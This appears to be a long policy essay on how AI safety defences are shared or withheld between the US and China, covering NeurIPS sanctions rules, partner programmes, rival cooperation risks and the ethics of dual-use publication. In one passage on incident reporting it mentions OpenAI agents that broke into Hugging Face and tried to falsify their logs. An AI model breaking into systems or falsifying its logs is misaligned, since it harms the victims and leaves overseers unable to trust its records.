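The new text, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, still treats peer review as a service that the conference can't provide to an SDN. It also excludes anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes" to be affiliated with one but doesn't define affiliation, so a doctoral student with a part-time job at a listed company can't tell whether she may submit a paper. The text also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department, which suggests that NeurIPS wrote it in a hurry.

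### What happened to the boycott

CAST softened its position on 31 March. According to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*, it still refused to pay for travel, but said researchers had a right to submit papers and that it wouldn't attach political or moral meaning to their choice. Authors could apply to have a 2026 paper recognised after a review by the relevant Chinese society.

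That assurance may not have been enough. In *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, April 2026), a Chinese scientist and former NeurIPS area chair said many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

It isn't clear how many Chinese papers NeurIPS lost. In late May, myhuiban's *Conference Information*, a conference-tracking site, still listed NeurIPS with the CCF's top grade, which is weak evidence that the CCF hadn't carried out its threat. NeurIPS also invited Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, to speak in Sydney in December. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he would be the first serving scholar from a mainland Chinese university or institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. So relations hadn't broken down, but one invitation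 is little evidence of whether thousands of Chinese authors kept submitting papers.

IJCAI, another AI conference, offers a rough comparison. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, reports that Chinese researchers sent it more than 4,000 papers in 2026, over 60% of the total, even though the CCF had lowered its grade from A to B. Official grades may matter less to authors than the CCF assumed when it made its threat, although submitting to a downgraded conference carries less political risk than defying a boycott. Many of those authors never reached the meeting in Germany, which an organiser attributed largely to visa refusals at the German consulate in Guangzhou.

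### The IEEE and Huawei

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American society that publishes many computing journals, then told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. Reviewers see manuscripts before publication, and the IEEE feared that showing them to Huawei could count as an export. The China Computer Federation protested. Within about a week the Commerce Department clarified that its rules didn't require the limits, and the IEEE lifted them.

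The IEEE's limits would have kept Huawei's employees from seeing other people's work a few months early, although Huawei could still submit its own papers. NeurIPS's first rule made little sense as a way of keeping knowledge from a rival, because Huawei could still have downloaded every paper at the conference but couldn't have presented any. If its researchers had found a better defence against jailbreaks, they would have missed the reviewers' criticism, and American developers would have been less likely to hear of the defence.

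The IEEE also had an answer from the regulator, whereas NeurIPS narrowed its rule based on its own reading of the law. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* therefore considers the 2026 solution more fragile than the IEEE's, since NeurIPS could reverse its decision if OFAC enforced sanctions more strictly.

### What the law requires and what caution adds

American organisations generally can't provide services to a Specially Designated National without permission, but it is uncertain whether reviewing a paper counts as a service. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* notes that no court has directly decided the question. Congress exempted information from sanctions, which protects a finished paper, but the exemption may not cover peer review because reviewers help to improve a paper before it is finished.

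OFAC has relaxed its position on related questions. In 2004, The Transmitter reports, it reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, so the IEEE could continue reviewing and copy-editing work from Iran and Cuba. In a 2024 settlement, it accepted that, under certain conditions, letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference isn't a prohibited service. Neither decision settles what a conference may do for an SDN's paper. So NeurIPS had some legal reason to exclude SDNs, but none to exclude Huawei.

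Organisations have an incentive to restrict more than the law requires. OFAC can fine them for accidental violations, up to a maximum of more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. NeurIPS would pay that fine, whereas an overcautious rule would mostly harm the authors who were turned away.

Individual researchers make similar calculations. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact" to be safe. His research is public, and American rules exempt fundamental research, but he is very careful with Chinese colleagues because he fears scrutiny. Mengye Ren of New York University, who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, said people worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university.

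Asking the regulator can resolve some of this doubt, as it did for the IEEE. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should have said whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

### Has collaboration fallen?

China and the United States are each other's main partners in AI research. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites a count of 64,325 joint publications between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times the US–British total. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications from 25 years, told The Wire China that US–Chinese collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. American restrictions were increasing then, but the pandemic began soon afterwards and also kept researchers apart, so the date alone doesn't show what caused the decline.

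US–Chinese collaboration at NeurIPS changed little between 2024 and 2025. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* counted 141 collaborations in 2025, compared with 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024. Their share of papers fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

None of these counts separates AI safety from the rest of AI, and a trend in joint safety research would be hard to detect at NeurIPS. If one paper in 20 concerned safety and the rate of collaboration were the same as in other AI research, there would have been about seven joint safety papers in 2025. The end of a single partnership between two research groups could change that figure noticeably.

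The evidence is better for American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to counter economic espionage but mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, began its own investigations into foreign influence in 2018.

In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied more than 113,000 American scientists, comparing those who had worked with partners in China with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After the National Institutes of Health began its investigations, the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the others, especially when the comparison accounted for the impact of their papers. This is fairly good evidence of a chilling effect, because events that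 disrupted all international research should have affected both groups. But a disruption specific to China could also have contributed.

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used CVs and publication records to measure how political tension between the United States and China affected research. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Scientists in China also cited American research much less, while Americans cited Chinese research as often as before. If researchers in China also read less American work, a defence published in the United States would reach fewer of them even if the paper itself were unrestricted.

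Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72% didn't feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and not everyone who thinks about leaving will leave. Still, the survey helps explain why scientists who have broken no rule change their behaviour.

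### The case for research security

Some of the dangers that prompted these investigations are real. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to American authorities about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. In 2018 Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that China's armed forces had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007, and found that some had concealed their military affiliation. A university can't judge the risk of a joint project if a collaborator hides who employs him.

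Access can also be one-sided, which favors the partner who learns a great deal but is allowed to share little in return. American laboratories publish much of their work and train many Chinese students, while Chinese law bars researchers from telling most foreigners about undisclosed software flaws.

The Chinese state can also direct researchers who would prefer to cooperate freely. CAST used money and recognition to discourage attendance at NeurIPS. The Standard reported in March 2026 that China had barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country during a review of its sale to Meta. An American who trusts a Chinese colleague still has to consider what officials might ask of that colleague.

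There is also an ethical case for excluding some companies, even if doing so protects no technology. A paper at a leading conference brings a company prestige and recruits, and one could argue that companies involved in repression shouldn't have these benefits. The US Treasury, for example, listed SenseTime over face-recognition software that could identify members of the Uyghur minority. But a conference that excluded companies for this reason would have to defend the policy openly as an ethical one, whereas NeurIPS presented its rule as a legal duty.

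### Who stops talking to whom

These concerns justify checks on undisclosed employers and limits on access to sensitive unpublished work, but not much suspicion of a Chinese student working on a defence that her supervisor intends to publish. Rules that treat both cases alike can drive away people American research depends on. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), studies of top AI papers have found that authors originally from China contribute at least as much to American AI research as authors from the United States. The professor who spoke to The Wire China said his university now gets hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

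Losing these people matters for protective techniques because they have the practical know-how that papers often leave out. A student who has built a defence in California can help a company in Beijing get it working. She may also take back knowledge that makes the company's models more capable, so a government that cares more about its lead than about the safety of Chinese models might still be willing to lose her. But excluding her may not preserve that lead, because she could do the same work for a laboratory elsewhere.

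Methods from China could also become harder to find. In the weeks after the NeurIPS announcement, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the events more competitive. If Chinese researchers start presenting their best defences there, in Chinese and without foreign reviewers, American developers will find it harder to learn about them and check whether they work.

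## What lies between full publication and secrecy?

Researchers can share a protective technique without publishing everything. They can publish the principle but keep the implementation private, wait until defenders are ready, or give the technique only to chosen partners. They can also work through a government testing institute or an industry body, or with a rival on a narrow subject. Selective sharing offers some protection, but it often excludes people the researchers would have liked to help.

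### Publishing only the principle

Anthropic described its filter in a paper but kept the trained filter and some details private. Readers in other countries could learn the idea and see evidence that it works. But attackers have no copy to practise on, and imitators have to do more of the work themselves. The researchers and their employer decide how much to withhold.

Publishing a description of a protective technique while withholding its code favors skilled readers, whatever their intentions. A leading Chinese laboratory can probably rebuild a filter from a good description, but a ministry in a small country probably can't, or it may build a version that fails. A developer that withholds code to slow down a rival may therefore mostly slow down defenders with less expertise.

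The developer can still help those defenders by running the filter on its own servers and letting foreign users send text to it. Only the text and the filter's results cross the border, and the developer can refuse suspicious customers. But a hospital that uses the service has to share its messages with a foreign company, and it loses its protection if the service stops. Customers of Fable 5 quickly lost access when the American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch the model off.

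### Waiting until defenders are ready

Delayed publication eventually gives other countries the whole technique, but the most exposed people get it first. A delay is useful when a new defence reveals the flaws in an old one, as Anthropic's second filter did. The developer can warn users of the old design privately and publish once they have switched.

A fixed publication date is common for flaws in ordinary software but suits AI less well, because retraining a model may take longer than writing a patch, and the maker of an open-weight model doesn't know who runs it. The technique's developer could instead wait until the main companies confirm that they have made the change, but if one never does, the technique is never published. A leak can also end the delay too early, as happened with the Log4j flaw.

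Delaying publication harms people who are unprotected. Suppose 20 companies use the old design and 2,000 have no defence. A six-month delay protects the 20 from attackers who would have read the paper, but it leaves the 2,000 without a defence they could have installed immediately.

### Giving it to chosen partners

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners were meant to use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners Anthropic named at the launch were American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

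The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to use its Daybreak programme to widen access and loosen those restrictions for defensive work.

Both programmes give participants an ability that is useful for defence, rather than a technique for protecting AI. Other countries mainly receive the repairs. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Kenya benefits without using the model. But no participant will check the software that a German tax office or a Brazilian bank wrote for itself, and those organisations may face attackers with comparable tools a few months later.

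The company chooses the partners, but its government can overrule it. When the US government first relaxed the June export order, it approved only American organisations to use Mythos 5. Foreign operators of power grids and hospitals had to wait, even in allied countries. A European government that relies on such a programme therefore depends on the US government's decisions as well as the company's.

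Adding partners makes a programme fairer but also harder to keep secret. If each partner receives a technique it could copy and has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% with 10 partners and 64% with 50. The risk is smaller when partners only use a model on the developer's servers because they have no weights to leak, though they can still misuse their access.

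### Sharing through institutes and industry bodies

A government testing institute can examine a model confidentially and share its findings with the developer or another government. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. Joint tests like this let institutes in different countries share results, methods and sometimes access to the model. The developer and the governments decide the terms, which can keep company secrets and dangerous test questions confidential.

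The main weakness of sharing findings through government AI safety institutes is that it leaves out many countries. Kenya helped found the institutes' international network in 2024, but China didn't, and most countries have no institute. A government may also keep a serious finding to itself because its spies could use it, as the United States has done with some software flaws.

Companies can share information directly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to tell one another about weaknesses and threats. A member could warn its competitors about a new jailbreak within days, without telling the public. But the members decide what to report, and competing firms outside the forum have no say and may never hear the warning.

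### Four risks of working with a rival

None of these arrangements is designed for a rival state. Bucknall and colleagues examine when it is reasonably safe to cooperate with a rival on technical AI safety, either by pursuing the same goal separately or by carrying out a project together, and they identify four risks.

Joint research with a rival might make AI systems everywhere more capable, including of doing harm. It might help the rival more than its partner and so narrow the partner's lead. It might expose secrets outside AI, since researchers must know a country's computer networks well to estimate how much damage AI could do to them. And the rival might use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

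Bucknall and colleagues then assess these risks for four kinds of work. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers used to train or run it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared software and computing power, and evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safe they are. The table summarizes their assessment.

| Area | Raises capability everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Lets the rival do harm |
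|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms known facts | Avoidable in many cases | Possible through inspections or details of chips | A back door could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely on established topics | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing less sensitive topics | No direct harm, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Possible, but perhaps little beyond existing tools | Possible, but partners might notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Back doors, or misuse of shared computers |
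| Evaluations | Indirect at most | Possible if partners share ways to get the best performance from a model | Likely for hacking, unlikely for bias | Limited for shared test sets, greater for joint testing |

Verification does well because it can be limited to checking a claim someone has already made. For example, if a state claims that it trained a model with no more than a certain amount of computing power, a method could confirm this without revealing how the model works. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

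Working with a rival on verification still carries some risk. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also notice its security systems, and a verification method built into chips may require detailed knowledge of how the chips work. To guard against back doors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the verification tools as open-source software and paying people who find flaws. Publishing the tools makes it safer to work with a rival, because outsiders can check what both sides have built.

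Protocols work well because they mostly contain what the participants already know. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how an outsider might confirm that a company protects its weights, without revealing the protection itself. The main danger is political. Governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries, and political pressure could make the science worse.

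Evaluations are riskier to share because testing a model well requires getting the best performance out of it. Researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions. Anyone who learned this for testing could also use it to build a better product. The risk also depends on what is being tested. A rival could use a shared hacking test to learn how close its model was to being a capable hacker, but would learn little of military value from a test of bias. The risk of sharing infrastructure varies too. A shared computing centre could be used to train dangerous models, while testing software such as Britain's Inspect gives away few secrets.

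These ratings are reasoned judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues didn't set out to measure the benefits of each kind of work. They also say their ranking is no reason to avoid infrastructure and evaluations altogether. Protocols are low in risk partly because they transfer little that is new. That limits their value where a country lacks a defence, but less so where its developers know about one and don't use it. The second problem seems to be more common in China.

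### Would it be safer to avoid technical subjects?

RAND proposes that the United States limit its engagement with China on AI security to non-technical matters. This would avoid most of the dangers RAND sees in sharing research, such as more efficient models and more reliable weapons. The rule is also easy to follow, because an official at a meeting can recognise source code more readily than judge whether a verification method exposes something about American chips.

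RAND's rule fits what Bucknall and colleagues say about protocols, which they consider suitable for governments partly because the work is less technical. The rule is a poor fit for verification, which is technical but which they also rate as low in risk. Without verification research, two governments could still make agreements about AI, but they would have trouble checking compliance.

A non-technical subject can also be sensitive. A plain account of how an AI agent broke into a power company might reveal an unrepaired flaw, while a technical study of how often a chatbot gives false answers in Swahili would help a rival very little. The four risks are therefore a better guide for researchers who have time to examine a project, and RAND's rule is a reasonable default for officials who don't.

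American researchers have also worked with Chinese colleagues on technical subjects. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. China still led in their last complete data, from before 2023, although most American AI safety papers had no foreign authors.

Unofficial meetings are another way to talk. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese scientists meet and issue joint statements, and at one of these meetings they recommended research on verification. The participants decide what to say, and they mostly share opinions and general knowledge. They can explore a subject before governments are willing to, but they can't commit governments to anything. A participant who knows secret work might also reveal some of it by accident.

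### The American–Chinese dialogue

Official talks have been rarer. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI", and it promises the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new name, according to Khaleej Times' *US,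 China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Accounts of when the dialogue began also differ. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would establish it and that a first session had already taken place. But Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that, in the American administration's view, the November talks would be the first. The White House's phrase, "next exchange", fits the Chinese account better.

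In the September texts, the two sides promised to exchange views, but not techniques. Bessent went further on 10 November, saying he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had also suggested discussing AI agents that escape control, and ways to keep criminals and terrorists from getting AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

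Bucknall and colleagues' analysis suggests that the risk of exchanging testing practices depends on the details. A checklist of when to test a model would be a protocol and fairly safe to share, but a method for drawing out a model's full ability to hack would help the other side build a model that is better at hacking.

The incident channel was just as vague. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental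 cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that before either government could pass on warnings, it would need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

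The leaders discussed AI before the deadline, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. The US government may count that discussion as the promised exchange. But neither government appears to have announced a separate session led by He and Bessent, or any exchange of testing practices.

The wider relationship between the United States and China makes a fuller exchange difficult. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. After the trip, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He still sees some value in talks that help each side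 understand the risks.

### Sharing without trust

Sceptics say that AI agreements with China can't be verified, so the United States should neither rely on them nor give anything up for them. The Shenzhen agreement supports their point. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a commander weighed a machine's recommendation or approved it without reading it.

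The incident channel has a similar weakness. If no alert comes, there may have been no incident, or the other government may have hidden one. If an alert comes, the recipient has to decide whether to believe that a cyberattack was an accident. The sender could offer computer logs as evidence, but logs may contain secrets. They can also be wrong. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs. Even so, an honest warning may be better for the sender than silence, because the victim might otherwise assume the attack was deliberate and retaliate.

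Sharing a defence doesn't always require the recipient to keep a promise. Bucknall and colleagues note that a state with a lead may share technology because it serves its own interests, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks. Suppose an American company gives Alibaba a better defence against planted instructions, and an American clinic's supplier runs an agent built on Alibaba's models. If Alibaba adopts the defence, the defence protects American patients' records whether or not the Chinese government keeps its other commitments.

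This argument works best for defences that the recipient's own customers want, such as protection against planted instructions. The sharer also has to consider what it loses if the recipient only studies the defence to find a way around it, or uses it to make a weapon reliable enough to deploy. For a filter that the American government depends on, that loss could outweigh the benefit to the clinic.

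When the recipient releases open-weight models, the sharer can at least download the next one and run the same attacks on it to check whether the protection has improved, without asking for an inspection.

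## Who is responsible for what a foreign government does with a published defence?

A government that uses a published defence to do wrong bears most of the blame. It is harder to say whether the researchers who published the defence share the blame, and whether people who went without a defence could blame researchers who withheld it.

Suppose a university laboratory invents a training method that keeps image-recognition software accurate despite disturbances in the image. The method would prevent many of the extra mistakes that software reading hospital scans may make when the scanner is unfamiliar or the patient has moved. A rival state could use the same method to stop camouflage patterns from fooling its targeting drones. As with DARPA's public tools, outsiders might never learn whether it had.

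### The duty to publish

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer imagined someone walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He said the walker ought to wade in, even if it means getting muddy clothes, because we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He argued that this applies however far away the victim is.

The laboratory would give up little by publishing the method, and publication might prevent missed tumours in thousands of hospitals. But the laboratory also has to consider harm to others. If the method helped drones kill people, those deaths would be comparable in importance to the missed tumours, and Singer's principle might not require publication. The benefit is also uncertain, because developers abroad often don't use published defences.

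Another argument for publishing is that some of the people who bear the risk have no say in the decision. A patient in Kenya, for example, may depend on imported scanning software but have no vote in the country that made it. Many democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. The laboratory can't hold a world vote, but it can consider this patient's interests and prepare to justify its decision to her. This doesn't settle whether it should publish, because the people the drones might hit have no say either.

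### The duty to withhold

We don't usually hold people responsible for what other adults freely choose to do. But Suzanne Uniacke, in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, argues that people are answerable for someone else's wrongdoing if they can reasonably foresee it and their own actions give the wrongdoer the means or the opportunity.

Uniacke gives the example of a bartender who knows that, despite taking care, he will almost certainly serve someone who then drives drunk and may kill a pedestrian. The driver is still to blame, but the bartender has to take the danger into account and has a stronger duty to prevent it than someone who served no drinks. Uniacke contrasts him with a person who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, knowing that they will torture a hostage in response. The refusal doesn't give the Gestapo the means to torture anyone.

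If the rival uses the laboratory's paper to improve its drones, the laboratory has supplied some of the means. Whether it could reasonably have foreseen this depends on what it knew. Almost any advance in computing might help some army, and if that were enough to make researchers responsible, they could publish very little. The case for withholding the paper is much stronger if the laboratory knows that camouflage is defeating the rival's drones and that the rival's engineers are looking for a solution.

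Many philosophers think the duty not to contribute to harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. On that view the drone victims have a stronger claim on the laboratory than the patients do, because withholding the method fails to help the patients but doesn't cause their illness. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would reply that a death from a missed tumour is as bad as a death from a drone strike.

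### How much blame would the laboratory share?

Lepora and Goodin give the most detailed account of this kind of blame in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). *On complicity and compromise* (2017), their short summary of the book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than accomplices, and each is fully responsible. Someone whose involvement has no causal effect, such as a person who pardons a past crime, is less than an accomplice.

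According to Lepora and Goodin, someone is an accomplice if they contribute voluntarily while knowing about the wrong and their own part in it, even if they don't want it to happen. Culpable ignorance of that part also counts, so the laboratory can't escape blame by deliberately not asking who might use its method.

The degree of blame depends on four factors that Lepora and Goodin set out: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary, gives their formula as

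blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Suppose the rival's drones deliberately attack a crowded market. The table compares the laboratory with two engineers who adapt its method for the drones. The scores are invented and range from 0 to 1.

| Who contributes | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
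| The laboratory, which publishes the method for hospitals | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.045 |
| An engineer who adapts it for money, knowing the plan | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| An engineer who adapts it and wants the market attacked | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.45 |

Nobody can measure these factors precisely, but the formula helps show where people disagree. A critic might say the laboratory contributed more because the rival couldn't have solved the problem alone, while a defender might reply that the rival would have found the method within months.

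Lepora and Goodin also grade a contribution by how close it is to the wrong, how reversible it is and how often it occurs. A paper is a distant contribution because many other people have to act before a drone flies. But nobody can undo its publication, whereas an engineer can stop helping.

Complicity also requires a wrong, so the laboratory isn't complicit if the rival uses its drones lawfully to repel an invasion. More reliable recognition might save civilians by helping a drone tell an ambulance from an army truck. The laboratory therefore has to judge what the rival is likely to do with its weapons as well as whether it will use the method.

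Publishing might still be right even if it would make the laboratory complicit. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong is itself wrong, but can be the right choice when it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Better scans might be such a good, but the laboratory would first have to look for a way to help hospitals without helping the drones.

### Does it matter that nobody intended the drones?

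The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, distinguishes harm that people intend from harm that they only foresee. In the standard example, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another bombs a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Under the doctrine, the first bombing is wrong but the second may be permissible, even if both kill the same number of people.

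The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists four traditional conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself. The agent must not intend the bad effect. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. The good effect must be important enough to justify the harm. The entry adds a fifth condition, that the agent must try to minimise the harm, and cites Michael Walzer's argument that this can require accepting some risk or giving up some benefit.

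The laboratory easily meets the first two conditions, since publishing a paper isn't wrong in itself and the laboratory doesn't want to help the rival improve its drones. It also meets the third, because hospitals would get better scans whether or not the drones improved.

The third condition would be harder to meet if the laboratory published so that the rival's drones would make fewer mistakes. It would then be improving a weapon as the means to its good end, much as the United States meant the Soviet Union to adopt nuclear locks. This would be no objection if the laboratory expected only fewer mistakes. But if it also expected the rival to use the better drones for unjust attacks, it couldn't call the improvement a side effect, because its plan depended on the improvement.

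Most of the disagreement is about the last two conditions. To judge whether the good justifies the harm, the laboratory has to compare patients saved with people killed, but it can't estimate either number well. It also has to minimise harm, so it can't publish everything if a more limited release would give hospitals the same benefit.

Uniacke thinks that research others might misuse isn't a typical case of double effect. The pilot can be nearly certain that his own bombs will kill civilians, whereas the laboratory foresees only a possible harm that depends on other people's choices. The doctrine also covers only what is permissible, so it might allow the laboratory to publish but can't establish a duty to do so.

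### Can the laboratory avoid the choice?

In *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2007) discuss research that can do both great good and great harm. One of their examples is a 2001 paper by Australian scientists who were trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice. The scientists accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and their technique might also make smallpox resistant to vaccines.

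Miller and Selgelid consider free inquiry a human right, so a government needs a strong reason to stop publication. Academics are entitled to publish work even if it damages their country's diplomacy or trade. But the right to life can override the right to publish if there is a high risk that someone will use the particular finding to kill. By this standard, a government couldn't suppress the image method merely to protect its companies' sales, but it might be able to if it had specific evidence about the drones.

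They also distinguish findings that someone could use directly to cause harm from findings that would first need much more research. The mousepox paper belongs to the first group because someone could try its technique on smallpox without changing it. The image method is probably closer to the second, since the rival would still have to adapt it to aerial pictures and build it into a weapon. If the laboratory also published code trained to recognise military vehicles, the rival would have much less work left to do.

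Miller and Selgelid recommend looking for a third option before choosing between publishing and withholding. The laboratory could publish only the test results and give the method to companies that make scanning software. But Miller and Selgelid concede that experts sometimes need only the general idea to work out the rest. A drone engineer who learned that training on certain distortions had worked for scans might try the same with aerial pictures.

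The image method is also harder to publish safely in part than many biological discoveries are. Scientists can sometimes describe a vaccine without explaining how to make the virus more deadly. But the image method does the same job in a scanner and a drone, so the laboratory has no dangerous part to leave out.

### Do compatriots count for more?

During the Second World War, American censors restricted research on the medical use of penicillin to keep its benefits from the Germans. Miller and Selgelid cite this as evidence that governments sometimes withhold even medical discoveries. The penicillin case resembles the laboratory's because the same drug could save a sick child or return a wounded soldier to battle.

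Those who defend withholding a discovery argue that a state has special duties to its own citizens, who pay for it, obey its laws and may have to fight for it. Most accept that a state may not kill innocent foreigners to benefit its citizens. But they see withholding as a failure to help, so they think a government may put its own soldiers first.

Opponents of favouring compatriots reply that people don't choose where they are born, and that a death matters equally in any country. They can also question whether withholding is only a failure to help. If the publishing country's companies sold the unreliable scanning software abroad, withholding the repair leaves foreigners exposed to a danger those companies created. Someone who favours compatriots could accept this second argument too.

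Suppose publishing the method would save 5 patients at home and 40 abroad, but the rival's improved drones would kill 10 of the publishing country's soldiers. If everyone counts equally, publication saves 45 lives and leads to 10 deaths. If the government counts each citizen as *w* foreigners, publication is better when 5*w* + 40 is greater than 10*w*, that is, when *w* is less than 8. A government could therefore give its own citizens several times the weight of foreigners and still publish.

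With different facts, both sides would agree. If publication saved 12 patients at home instead of 5, both would favour it, because it would prevent more deaths among citizens than it led to. If it saved 5, as in the original example, but the drones would also kill 60 civilians in a third country, both would favour withholding, because publication would then lead to more deaths both at home and abroad.

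Withholding a defence can also endanger both citizens and foreigners. Hospitals in the country that withholds it may buy scanning software from foreign companies that don't know the method. The method may have a flaw that outside researchers would have found if it had been published. A rival's unreliable drone might mistake an airliner for a bomber and start a war, though the rival might use a more reliable drone more often. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have to consider these dangers.

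In 1988 Goodin proposed a way to reconcile the two views. He argued that everyone has general duties to everyone else, and that states take special care of their own citizens because dividing the work this way is usually effective. On his account, other states have to help people whose own state can't protect them. A government could then give priority to its own hospitals but couldn't ignore patients in a country where nobody can develop the method.

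### Who should decide?

The researchers understand the method best, but they usually don't know what intelligence agencies know about the rival's drones. Miller and Selgelid point out that the scientists and editors behind the mousepox paper had no access to secret information about who might hold smallpox. Researchers also build careers on publications, which may bias them towards publishing.

A university or company can check its researchers' judgement, but it has interests of its own. A company might keep the method secret to sell better scanners, or publish it to attract staff, and neither reason has much to do with how the method would affect patients or the use of drones.

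The state has access to intelligence and a duty to protect its citizens. But Miller and Selgelid expect governments to give security too much weight and to seek more control than they need. Foreign patients can't vote an official out, so they have little protection against this bias.

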